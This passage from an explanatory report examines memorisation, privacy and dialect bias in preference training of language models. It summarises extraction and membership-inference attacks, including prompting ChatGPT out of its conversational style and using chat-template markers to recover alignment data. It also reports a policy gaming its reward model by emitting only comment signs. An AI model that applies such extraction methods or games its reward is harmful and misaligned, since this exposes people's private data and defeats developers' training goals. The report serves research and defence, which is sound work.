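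$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta d, \qquad d = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The change depends on the current gap $d$, which reflects every earlier comparison, and every later change starts from the parameters that this one produced. Subtracting one user's step at the end therefore doesn't give the model that would have existed without that user. The sure method is to train the reward model again without the record.

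The developer would then have to retrain the policy as well. The policy learned from scores on its own answers and may never have processed the user's chat, but the chat influenced those scores. In the example, if the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the withdrawal changes the ideal odds in favour of A from about 58 to 1 to about 49 to 1. If raters have since compared answers from that policy, the chat has had some influence on those comparisons too. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, but it trains the policy directly on the conversation.

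When a model is trained on millions of comparisons instead of 100, one person's data usually has a tiny effect on its behaviour. This is a reasonable argument against retraining a large model after every deletion request. The argument is weaker if the model has stored a distinctive passage from that person's chat, and only experiments can show whether it has.

Regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to delete the model. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy personal data and the algorithms built with it. One involved Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The commission had taken no such action against a large chatbot developer when the study appeared. Destroying a model makes sense when a company had no right to most of its data, but a regulator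 is unlikely to order it over one conversation. The Allen Institute for AI has built language models that let data owners decide when their data is active. A reward model with that property would make withdrawing data much more meaningful.

### An inherited harm that ratings make worse

Training on people's chats and work files without their meaningful consent is an inherited harm. Developers had already done the same with scraped text and pictures. If they dropped the preference step, they could still use the chats for next-token training and the files for instruction tuning, so the people named in them would be no better protected.

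Collecting users' ratings poses a different risk in chatbots than it did in older services. A thumbs up on a streaming site is attached to a film the company already had, but a thumbs up in a chatbot is attached to a private conversation and can bring that conversation into training even after the user has opted out. RLHF also adds a reward model, which the developer would have to retrain to fully remove the conversation's influence.

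Remedies that apply before training should still work. King and colleagues recommend asking users to opt in and filtering personal information out of chats by default. Companies could also ask users, each time they click thumbs up or thumbs down, whether they want to share the rest of the conversation. Deletion is a much weaker remedy than it was for a stored file, because the model may already have learned from a chat by the time the user asks to delete it.

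## Experiments on what models memorise from preference data

Researchers can test whether a model has stored a distinctive passage from someone's chat. They ran such tests on other systems, mostly using two kinds of attack, years before developers trained chatbots on ratings.

In membership inference, the milder attack, someone who already has a record works out whether it was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's online services. A model often behaves differently on records it trained on than on new ones, for example by being more confident. The researchers trained imitation models on data they controlled, then trained another model to recognise the difference. On retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's service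 and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It exceeded 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas. Membership can itself be private, because if a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who finds out that a person's record was in the training set learns the diagnosis.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered training text from OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 600,000 passages with the model and selected 1,800 that looked memorised, mostly because GPT-2 predicted them unusually well. They confirmed that 604 were training text. Of these, 46 named private individuals or others outside the news, and 32 contained contact details. Some of the text had appeared on only one web page. On average, GPT-2 predicted new text almost as well as its training text, so good average performance doesn't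 rule out memorisation of particular passages.

Preference training did not remove memorised text from ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the chatbot abandon its conversational style, after which it emitted training data 150 times as often. That data came from before the preference step, so the result does not show whether a model also memorises preference data.

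### Following code through three stages

Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). They trained models to fill gaps in computer programs, as coding assistants do. These assistants can collect preferences continually, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion with a key press or types something else.

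The researchers had a large model write 6,554 short Python programs about cryptographic tasks. They used 3,562 to test whether a model memorised an ordinary line of code, and labelled all those lines good. The other 2,992 programs each opened a file. In about half of these, they replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal, such as a research folder belonging to "MeganCollins", and labelled the result good. They left the rest unchanged and labelled them bad. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs.

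A model can complete a line correctly without having memorised it. If a program contains `range(10`, for example, the closing bracket is easy to predict. The team therefore counted a line as memorised only if the trained model reproduced it and a control model that had never trained on these programs did not. The copy could differ from the original by up to about 10% of its characters, or six in a 60-character line. The team also excluded very short lines and lines that a model could copy from elsewhere in the same program.

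They then put the programs into different stages of training. Fine-tuning here means next-token training, as in instruction tuning. The table also includes identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO.

| Where the programs entered training | Ordinary lines memorised | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
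| IPO, model with 2 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, model with 7 billion parameters | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model reduced memorisation of ordinary lines about twentyfold compared with fine-tuning. This was a fairly demanding test, because the reinforcement learning step used the beginnings of the same programs as prompts, so the policy could have produced the missing lines and received a high score for them.

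Reinforcement learning was much less effective at removing what a model had already memorised. In a separate run, the model had memorised 319 ordinary lines after fine-tuning, and 43% to 47% of them stayed memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. For the invented paths, the result depended on the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The fine-tuned model reproduced the paths in 54.8% of cases. This rate didn't change after reinforcement learning with a strong penalty, but it fell to 46.8% with a moderate penalty and 12.6% with a weak one. According to the paper's summary, most memorised examples stay memorised, which is true of the paths under the two stronger penalties but not of the ordinary lines.

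Prompts used only for reinforcement learning had a small risk of being memorised. After 70 passes through the data, the policy had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them, even with a weak penalty. In a shorter run, a tenfold increase in the learning rate nearly doubled prompt memorisation. Prompt memorisation stayed below 1% when the team repeated parts of the study with larger models, other code and ordinary conversation.

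The experiment is a limited guide to chatbots. Its labels, like a thumbs up, apply to single completions rather than pairs of answers. The researchers also invented the sensitive data, so they knew what to look for, whereas a company with millions of real chats does not. And a test for near-copies misses cases where a model reveals someone's illness in different words.

### Why the reward model blocks most individual examples

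Fine-tuning gives the model the exact text and raises the probability of each token in turn. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to produce the text itself before the reward model can reward it. Suppose a private file path is 20 tokens long and the starting model gives each correct token a 50% chance. The chance of writing the whole path is

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.00000095,$$

or about one in a million. Even 1,000 attempts at the same prompt would have only a 0.1% chance of producing it once.

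The score also contains little information, because it is one number for the whole answer and doesn't show which characters would have been better. A reward model that has learned to give high scores to paths containing people's names will probably score thousands of other paths about as highly as the real one. Pappu and colleagues call the reward a low-information signal for the same reason.

The KL penalty also helps, but it does not guarantee protection. In the formula for the ideal policy, a text that starts with a probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all other answers together if its reward is about $14\beta$ higher than theirs. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a lead of only 1.4. A reward model that had singled out one private path could therefore, in principle, pass it on to the policy. In practice, the main protection is that training rarely finds the path.

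When Pappu and colleagues weakened the penalty, the policy answered every prompt with a single hash sign, which begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs, and all the ordinary lines had been labelled good, so the researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. To remove this shortcut, they trained another reward model on the file-path programs alone, but they still found no memorised paths in the policy.

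All this protects users' data from people who can query the policy, but someone with access to the reward model might still be able to tell what it was trained on. In the same study, reward models trained on the file-path programs gave the good ones high scores and the bad ones low scores, while a reward model that had not been trained on them scored both groups about the same. A company that shares a reward model should therefore test it separately.

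### Direct preference methods

DPO has no such barrier. For one comparison, its training step is proportional to

$$\psi\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big),$$

where $\psi$, a number between 0 and 1, is large when the policy still favours the rejected answer. Every step acts on the probabilities of the two actual texts. IPO uses a different loss but also trains on them directly, which would explain why it memorised ordinary lines about as often as fine-tuning did.

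The IPO result is less decisive than it looks, however. Pappu and colleagues ran IPO on Gemma models and RLHF on a Gemini model, so the models differed as well as the methods. The rates for the invented paths were also close, at 0.6% for IPO and zero for RLHF.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, made a closer comparison, using membership inference. They trained several open models with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. One dataset came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated answers with more votes as preferred. The attack measures how much training raised the probability of the chosen answer and subtracts the same measure for the rejected one:

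$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

A high value suggests that the comparison was in the training set. The reported score is the chance that a random comparison from the training set gets a higher value than a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Mistral-7B, the score was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO.

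On IMDB film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, the gap between DPO (0.56) and PPO (0.51) nearly disappeared. Feng and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to require memorisation. With DPO, Mistral-7B could distinguish the chosen texts from the rejected ones over 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data. Smaller GPT-2 models, for which the task was presumably harder, leaked more.

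The attacker must also have the prompt and both answers, and be able to read probabilities from the trained model and a suitable reference model. These conditions are realistic for open models but not for most commercial chatbots. Older attacks that examine one answer at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.63 against the same DPO model on Stack Exchange. The paper's theoretical argument that DPO leaks more is weaker than its experiments, because the argument leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that training reaches a perfect optimum.

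### Training data recovered from open models

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave open chat models little more than the special marker that begins a user's turn. These markers usually enter training only after the web-text stage. The models continued with questions and answers, many of which closely resembled real examples from their later training. This result is surprising if reinforcement learning makes its training data hard to recover.

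The team generated a million samples from OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and searched for the fine-tuning example nearest to each. They estimate that character matching undercounts what can be recovered by at least a factor of ten. For example, one generated arithmetic problem had the same question, correct answer and working as a training example, but different wrong options. It scored 0.70 for character similarity, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 on a measure of similar meaning.

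They then trained a fresh base model on about 930,000 recovered examples. It performed nearly as well as the original on most tests, but scored 50% rather than 66% on one. This is mainly a commercial risk, because a competitor could reproduce the benefit of expensive data without copying any of it word for word.

More surprisingly, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions verbatim. Training had also made the model more likely to generate many of the questions, with some probabilities rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The researchers could not explain why.

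This only partly conflicts with the Google study. Pappu and colleagues also found that a policy can memorise its prompts, although rarely, and Barbero and colleagues give no comparable rate for reinforcement learning. Barbero's team also used a looser measure, which accounts for some of the difference in tone between the two papers. More importantly, neither of the team's main experiments tested preference data. They searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples rather than its 378,000 preference comparisons, and Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on questions with checkable answers.

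A rise in probability is also ambiguous, because training on algebra may raise the probability a model assigns to all algebra questions, including ones it never trained on. Comparing training questions with similar ones that were left out shows whether the rise is specific to the training questions. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) made this comparison for written solutions to mathematics problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model predicted the training solutions better than the others by 0.16 nats, a unit of log-probability. After reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer, both groups had shifted by almost the same amount, and the gap was below 0.01 nats.

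That supports the idea that reinforcement learning leaves few traces of text the model isn't trained to imitate, though it doesn't prove there are none. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes looking for changes in a model's rewards and behaviour, since a model can learn from a question without getting better at reciting the solution.

### Older memories can become easier to reach

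Reinforcement learning may also expose private text that its own training data did not contain. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models to answer 1,052 questions about facts such as a little-known person's birthday. None of the questions contained an email address. Before and after this training, the researchers asked each model for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails a US regulator made public. They had excluded addresses that someone could guess from the employee's name.

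The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, recalled 31 of the 200 addresses before training and 74 afterwards. The smallest model recalled one before and ten afterwards. None of the models produced any of 100 invented addresses, so they were not simply guessing more, and DeepSeek's rate of refusals did not change. A company that checked only refusals and general ability before release would have missed the leak.

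In the Google study, by contrast, reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty made a model reproduce fewer memorised paths. The reward probably explains the difference. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded the recall of obscure facts, used no KL penalty, and got a model that was better at recalling such facts, including private ones. They also reported each model at the point in training where recall was highest, which maximises the apparent increase. Nobody has shown the same effect with a reward model trained on human preferences, but raters who consistently favour specific, detailed answers could plausibly cause it.

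DPO can also reduce leakage of personal data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used it for this purpose after fine-tuning, and it worked well on the larger models, though no method stopped all leakage. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' results, because a model can learn from DPO to withhold patients' names while still showing signs of which comparisons it trained on.

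The evidence on whether larger models memorise more is mixed. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorised more web text. *TRAP* (2026), a controlled study of fine-tuning, found no consistent effect of size when training stopped at the point of best performance on held-out data. Training past that point increased memorisation, as did small datasets and high learning rates. Preference datasets are tiny compared with web text, so developers who train on them directly have good reason to stop early.

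### Hiding which answer a rater chose

A preference can be sensitive. Someone who compares two answers about abortion law may reveal a political or religious view, even if the prompt and both answers are public. Differential privacy can limit what anyone learns about that choice. It requires that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

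The simplest way to do this for a choice between two answers is randomised response, which dates from survey research in the 1960s. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) applied it to reward models. A program records the rater's real choice with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ and the opposite choice with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^\varepsilon}.$$

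At $\varepsilon = 1$ the program flips about 27% of choices, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ about 5%. Suppose an attacker thinks a rater is equally likely to have chosen either answer, then sees A recorded. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the attacker can be only 73% sure that the rater chose A. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the attacker can be 95% sure, so the rater's choice has little protection.

The developer can still learn what raters prefer as a group. If 600 of 1,000 raters choose A and $\varepsilon = 1$, the records will show about 546 choices of A. Since the developer knows $q$, it can correct for the flips:

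$$\frac{0.546 - 0.269}{1 - 2 \times 0.269} \approx 0.60.$$

The correction magnifies random error, so the developer would need nearly five times as many comparisons for the same precision. Skipping the correction is worse, because it would unintentionally change the model's behaviour. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the altered records gives A a lead of 0.19 instead of 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would then favour A by about 6 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

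*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias in DPO by randomising the training step instead of the record. For a comparison where $\psi = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, its method takes a step of 1.08 toward the chosen answer 73% of the time and an equal step away from it 27% of the time. The average step is still 0.5, but no single step reliably reveals the choice.

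The experiments used Anthropic's public preference data and a model with 3 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO trained the model to favour the human choice in 64.8% of new comparisons. At $\varepsilon = 1$, simple flipping reduced this to 60.3%, and the new method to 63.6%. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the figures were 58.6% and 59.4%. Protecting the whole record, including the text, reduced accuracy much more. The standard technique for this limits each example's influence and adds noise to every parameter update. Even with weak protection, at $\varepsilon = 16$, accuracy was only 55%, and training took six times as long.

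Jiang and colleagues also point out that developers often fine-tune on the preferred answers before starting DPO, which reveals the choices before any noise protects them. They solve this by fine-tuning on both answers equally.

### What label privacy leaves exposed

Randomised response protects only the choice. In the divorce example from the previous section, it would leave uncertain whether the woman liked the email to her lawyer, but the details of her husband's drinking and the doctor's message would go into the training set unchanged.

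Researchers usually assume that the text needs no protection. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes prompts as "not sensitive" because they come from collections that are already public. The assumption is reasonable when paid raters compare summaries of public Reddit posts, but it is wrong for most private chats. Jiang and colleagues say that their method is insufficient when the prompts or answers are sensitive.

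The guarantee also weakens when one person makes many choices. If someone rates 20 pairs that all reveal the same political view, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each, their combined evidence can change an attacker's odds by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A developer can instead limit the total privacy loss for each person, as *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* does, but this generally requires more noise. Label privacy also does not cover the identity documents and screen images that a platform such as Outlier may hold about the rater.

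Newer methods protect more of the data. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects whole prompts during reinforcement learning. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds noise only while training the reward model. Anything the developer later computes from that reward model, including the trained policy, has the same privacy guarantee, provided the later steps don't use the private data again. A developer that trained a private reward model on users' chats and then used the same chats as prompts would lose much of this protection.

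### An inherited harm whose size depends on the method

Preference-based training inherited memorisation from earlier machine learning. Classifiers leaked their training records and language models recited web pages before either had a preference step. That step changes how much models memorise. In the Google experiment, training a reward model on private code was much safer than fine-tuning on it, so a company that replaced RLHF with fine-tuning on users' best-rated chats would probably make memorisation worse. DPO and similar methods lose most of that protection, at least on tasks hard enough that memorising helps.

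If a developer is going to use sensitive chats anyway, the evidence favours using them only to train the reward model, and keeping them out of fine-tuning, DPO and the prompts for reinforcement learning. That evidence comes from fairly small models and from public or invented data, not from real users' ratings of a leading chatbot. The older remedies still apply, but they protect different parts of the data. Randomised response hides a rater's choice with little loss of accuracy, while protecting the words in a chat requires removing them before training or accepting a much less accurate model.

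## Dialect bias in toxicity classifiers and reward models

Randomised response hides what a rater chose, but the choices and any prejudice behind them still shape the model. Dialect is a good test case because researchers have measured similar bias in toxicity classifiers, reward models and chatbots. Millions of people, most of them Black Americans, speak African American English. It has consistent rules. For example, "she fun" leaves out a form of "to be", and "he be walking to school" describes a habit. People who don't speak it often hear it as careless or rude.

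### Toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. The team estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from. Tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

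The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users. The second classifier's rates of false "abusive" labels were 26% and 4.5%, respectively. It also labeled as harmless 30.5% of the white-associated tweets that workers had marked as spam, abusive or hateful, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English. Overall accuracy did not reveal these disparities, because the second classifier was about equally accurate for both groups and the first was more accurate on African American English.

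Some of the gap may have other causes. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. The smaller collection also began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which could have picked up harmless tweets by Black users who had reclaimed a slur.

These problems matter less for the team's experiment on instructions, because every set of instructions used the same tweets. Mechanical Turk workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet and different workers for each set of instructions. With ordinary instructions, workers said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The race instructions also reduced how often workers were offended themselves,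 from 26.9% to 18.0%.

A few sentences of instruction changed many labels. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The team did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrongful flags the instructions would have prevented.

### The same test on reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for the same bias. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They then used software that applies grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English.

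All 17 models became worse at picking the better answer, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. On average, errors rose from about 22% of comparisons to 26%. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred the answer with the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Training a chatbot with such a reward model could make it less safe for people who write in this dialect.

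The models also gave lower scores to the rewritten answers. Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model scored answers in mainstream English higher. The rewriting may partly explain this. In an earlier study, speakers of the dialect rated text produced by the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may give awkward text a lower score in any dialect.

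Results were much less consistent for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their translations, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two had no significant preference. This test had its own weakness, because the tweets were not responses to prompts and the researchers had to leave the prompt blank. The evidence that reward models judge African American English less accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give it lower scores.

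It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites a study in which speakers of African American English liked chatbots less as the chatbots used more of the dialect's features. Another study found that African American users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when a tool failed to recognise their dialect and when it tried to imitate it. A reward model's preference for replies in mainstream English may therefore match what many of these users want, unlike errors in judging which reply is safe or helpful.

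### What feedback training left alone

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues measured prejudice in language models before and after feedback training. They gave the models a tweet in African American English or standard English and asked what the writer tends to be like. The prompt never mentioned race, so any difference revealed covert prejudice. To measure overt prejudice, they asked about African Americans directly. They then scored each model's favoured adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

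| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for African Americans (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of the dialect (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt improvement was statistically significant, but the small covert change was not. Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that feedback training widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice, but it widened because overt associations improved, and covert prejudice did not measurably grow. The comparison also doesn't isolate the preference step, since GPT-3.5 had also been instruction-tuned.

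Covert prejudice can still affect decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models in the study convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

The researchers think this happens because people know about overt racism and filter it out, while common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A rater can reject a racist sentence on reading it, but can't tell from one polite answer to one user whether the model would have answered another user better.

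Newer reward models are also uneven in their biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. This doesn't show up in averages because the two tendencies cancel out. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly sometimes preferred an irrelevant answer to a coherent one containing a stereotype.

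### More recent tests

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) complicates the findings of *Rejected Dialects*. Eight reward models scored texts significantly differently depending on dialect, and two did not. But every model favoured standard English on some types of task and African American English on others. Words found only in the dialect earned higher scores on average, which is evidence against a simple penalty for unfamiliar words. In reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, instruction tuning reversed the average gap instead of removing it. Such inconsistent reward signals are unlikely to correct a bias that comes from web text.

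The bias is more consistent in finished models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 real tweets and their translations. All six tended to continue a tweet in standard English even when it began in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. De Timmerman and colleagues found a similar pattern with recorded conversations. Of the models they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on was the best at recognising the dialect's grammar but used it least when continuing a conversation.

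Comparing texts directly can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues asked three models to score 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the standard English versions more favorably, even when they read each tweet alone. When they read both versions together, the gaps grew for most traits, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Preference data also consists of side-by-side comparisons, so the result matters if a developer uses models as judges. The experiment doesn't show whether human raters react the same way.

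None of these studies tested the leading chatbots of late 2026, and a finished model's behaviour doesn't show which training step caused it.

### How training enlarges a split among raters

A preference step can enlarge a bias even if no rater is strongly prejudiced. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the starting model gives both equally often. As in the earlier example of a withdrawn rating, the reward model gives A a lead of $\Delta r = \log(0.6/0.4)$, so the ideal policy's odds of A over B are

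$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{\Delta r/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, and the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other answer.

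Training toxicity classifiers also discards minority votes, because developers often collect several votes on each item and keep only the majority's label. The table compares this with preference training. Its second column shows how often most of a random panel of five raters would vote for A.

| Raters who prefer A | Panels of five with a majority for A | Policy gives A, $\beta = 1$ | Policy gives A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
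|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 59% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 68% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% | 99.98% |

Voting exaggerates the majority less than a policy with a small $\beta$ does. A classifier that must answer yes or no then removes the minority view entirely, because it always picks the more likely label. But a website can also check the classifier's score, see that it is only 68%, and have a person review the tweet. A chatbot's user sees only one answer, with no sign that raters disagreed about it.

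In practice, starting models rarely use different dialects equally often. Suppose a model writes in African American English 5% of the time in some situation, and raters prefer standard English by 60 to 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would use African American English in about one of every 1,100 answers. Web text and rater preferences both contribute to this result, and neither has to be extreme.

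Real training may not reach these figures, and developers often want a policy that strongly prefers the majority's answer. If 60% of raters spot an arithmetic mistake and 40% miss it, a policy that reproduced the split would be wrong 40% of the time. However, the formula gives the same result whether the minority is mistaken or has different tastes.

### Who the raters were

When a policy magnifies small majorities among raters, the makeup of the rater pool matters a lot. About half of InstructGPT's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, so at most about half could have been American, and probably fewer still grew up with African American English. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant used American crowd workers. According to Casper and colleagues, the initial pool was 82% white, and 68% of those hired from it were white.

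These figures are old, and they don't show that either group rated any dialect lower. Later panels are harder to describe. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis surveyed the documentation for six families of models and found little about how developers choose annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

### Do the labels measure preferences?

This assumes that the 60% and the 40% really prefer what they chose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

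They propose four checks. A developer can show raters the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or compare a rater's judgements on items that involve the same value. Someone with a real preference should mostly give consistent answers, but consistent answers don't prove that a rater is judging the right thing. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass every check, and a rater whose judgement had shifted steadily under strain might pass too.

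The researchers examined two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They checked how often one person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so it depends heavily on how one chooses the pairs.

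One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0. The team classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and answer. It judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Because the team selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

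The paper's most prominent result concerns harm labels in PluriHarms. According to the paper's summary, removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. But the 13.19 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If both halves gave equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

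The team repeatedly drew panels of five raters and judged a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn from only the more consistent half of the raters instead of all of them, and for 11 prompts when they were drawn from only the less consistent half. If the 18.6% figure combines these two counts, removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict for about 11% of the prompts.

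The measure of consistency behind both numbers is also debatable. It divides the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will vary more than someone who rates them all 90, and so will look less consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

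Both datasets use scores, whereas most preference training uses comparisons. People may be more consistent when comparing two answers than when choosing a number, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons probably reflect stable preferences. They also leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. Their evidence is strong enough to justify repeating some items in every preference dataset, which they estimate would add about 5% to the cost, but not to justify discarding half the raters.

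### Do the old remedies still work?

Classification researchers have suggested several ways to deal with disagreement and bias among annotators. None of the studies above tests whether these methods work in preference training, but the mathematics gives some idea.

The simplest remedy is to keep every annotator's label instead of the majority's. This solves much of the problem for a classifier, which can learn to predict that 60% of people would find a tweet offensive. A reward model can learn the same split, as in the example above, but when $\beta$ is 0.1 the policy still gives the response the majority prefers 98% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would protect the minority's preference, but would also weaken the training on questions where the majority is right.

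A further step is to model the disagreement between raters. Suppose the 60/40 split in favour of A comes from two groups. The first makes up 60% of raters and chooses A 90% of the time, while the second chooses it only 15% of the time. Together they choose A $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$ of the time, so a single reward model cannot distinguish this case from one where every rater chooses A 60% of the time. A separate reward model for each group could capture the difference, and the policy could then serve both groups.

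To adapt to a group's preferences, a chatbot has to know which group a user belongs to. Guessing from dialect is risky, because people who share a dialect don't all want the same thing. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite evidence that telling a model to match a speaker's variety of English increased stereotyping. Asking the user is safer. Models of rater disagreement also need reliable labels, or they will mistake inconsistent scoring for differences in preference, as with the person who scored "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

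Recruiting a wider panel may help only a little if the developer still pools everyone's choices. Say that 60% of the existing raters prefer A, but only 20% of African American English speakers do. If those speakers go from none of the panel to 10% of it, support for A falls from 60% to 56%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy still gives A 92% of the time. African American English speakers would have to make up a quarter of the panel to split its choices evenly. A developer could instead collect enough of their judgements to measure their preferences separately, or ask them to rate the conversations that involve their dialect. Widening the panel would not necessarily change its reliability, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency among raters.

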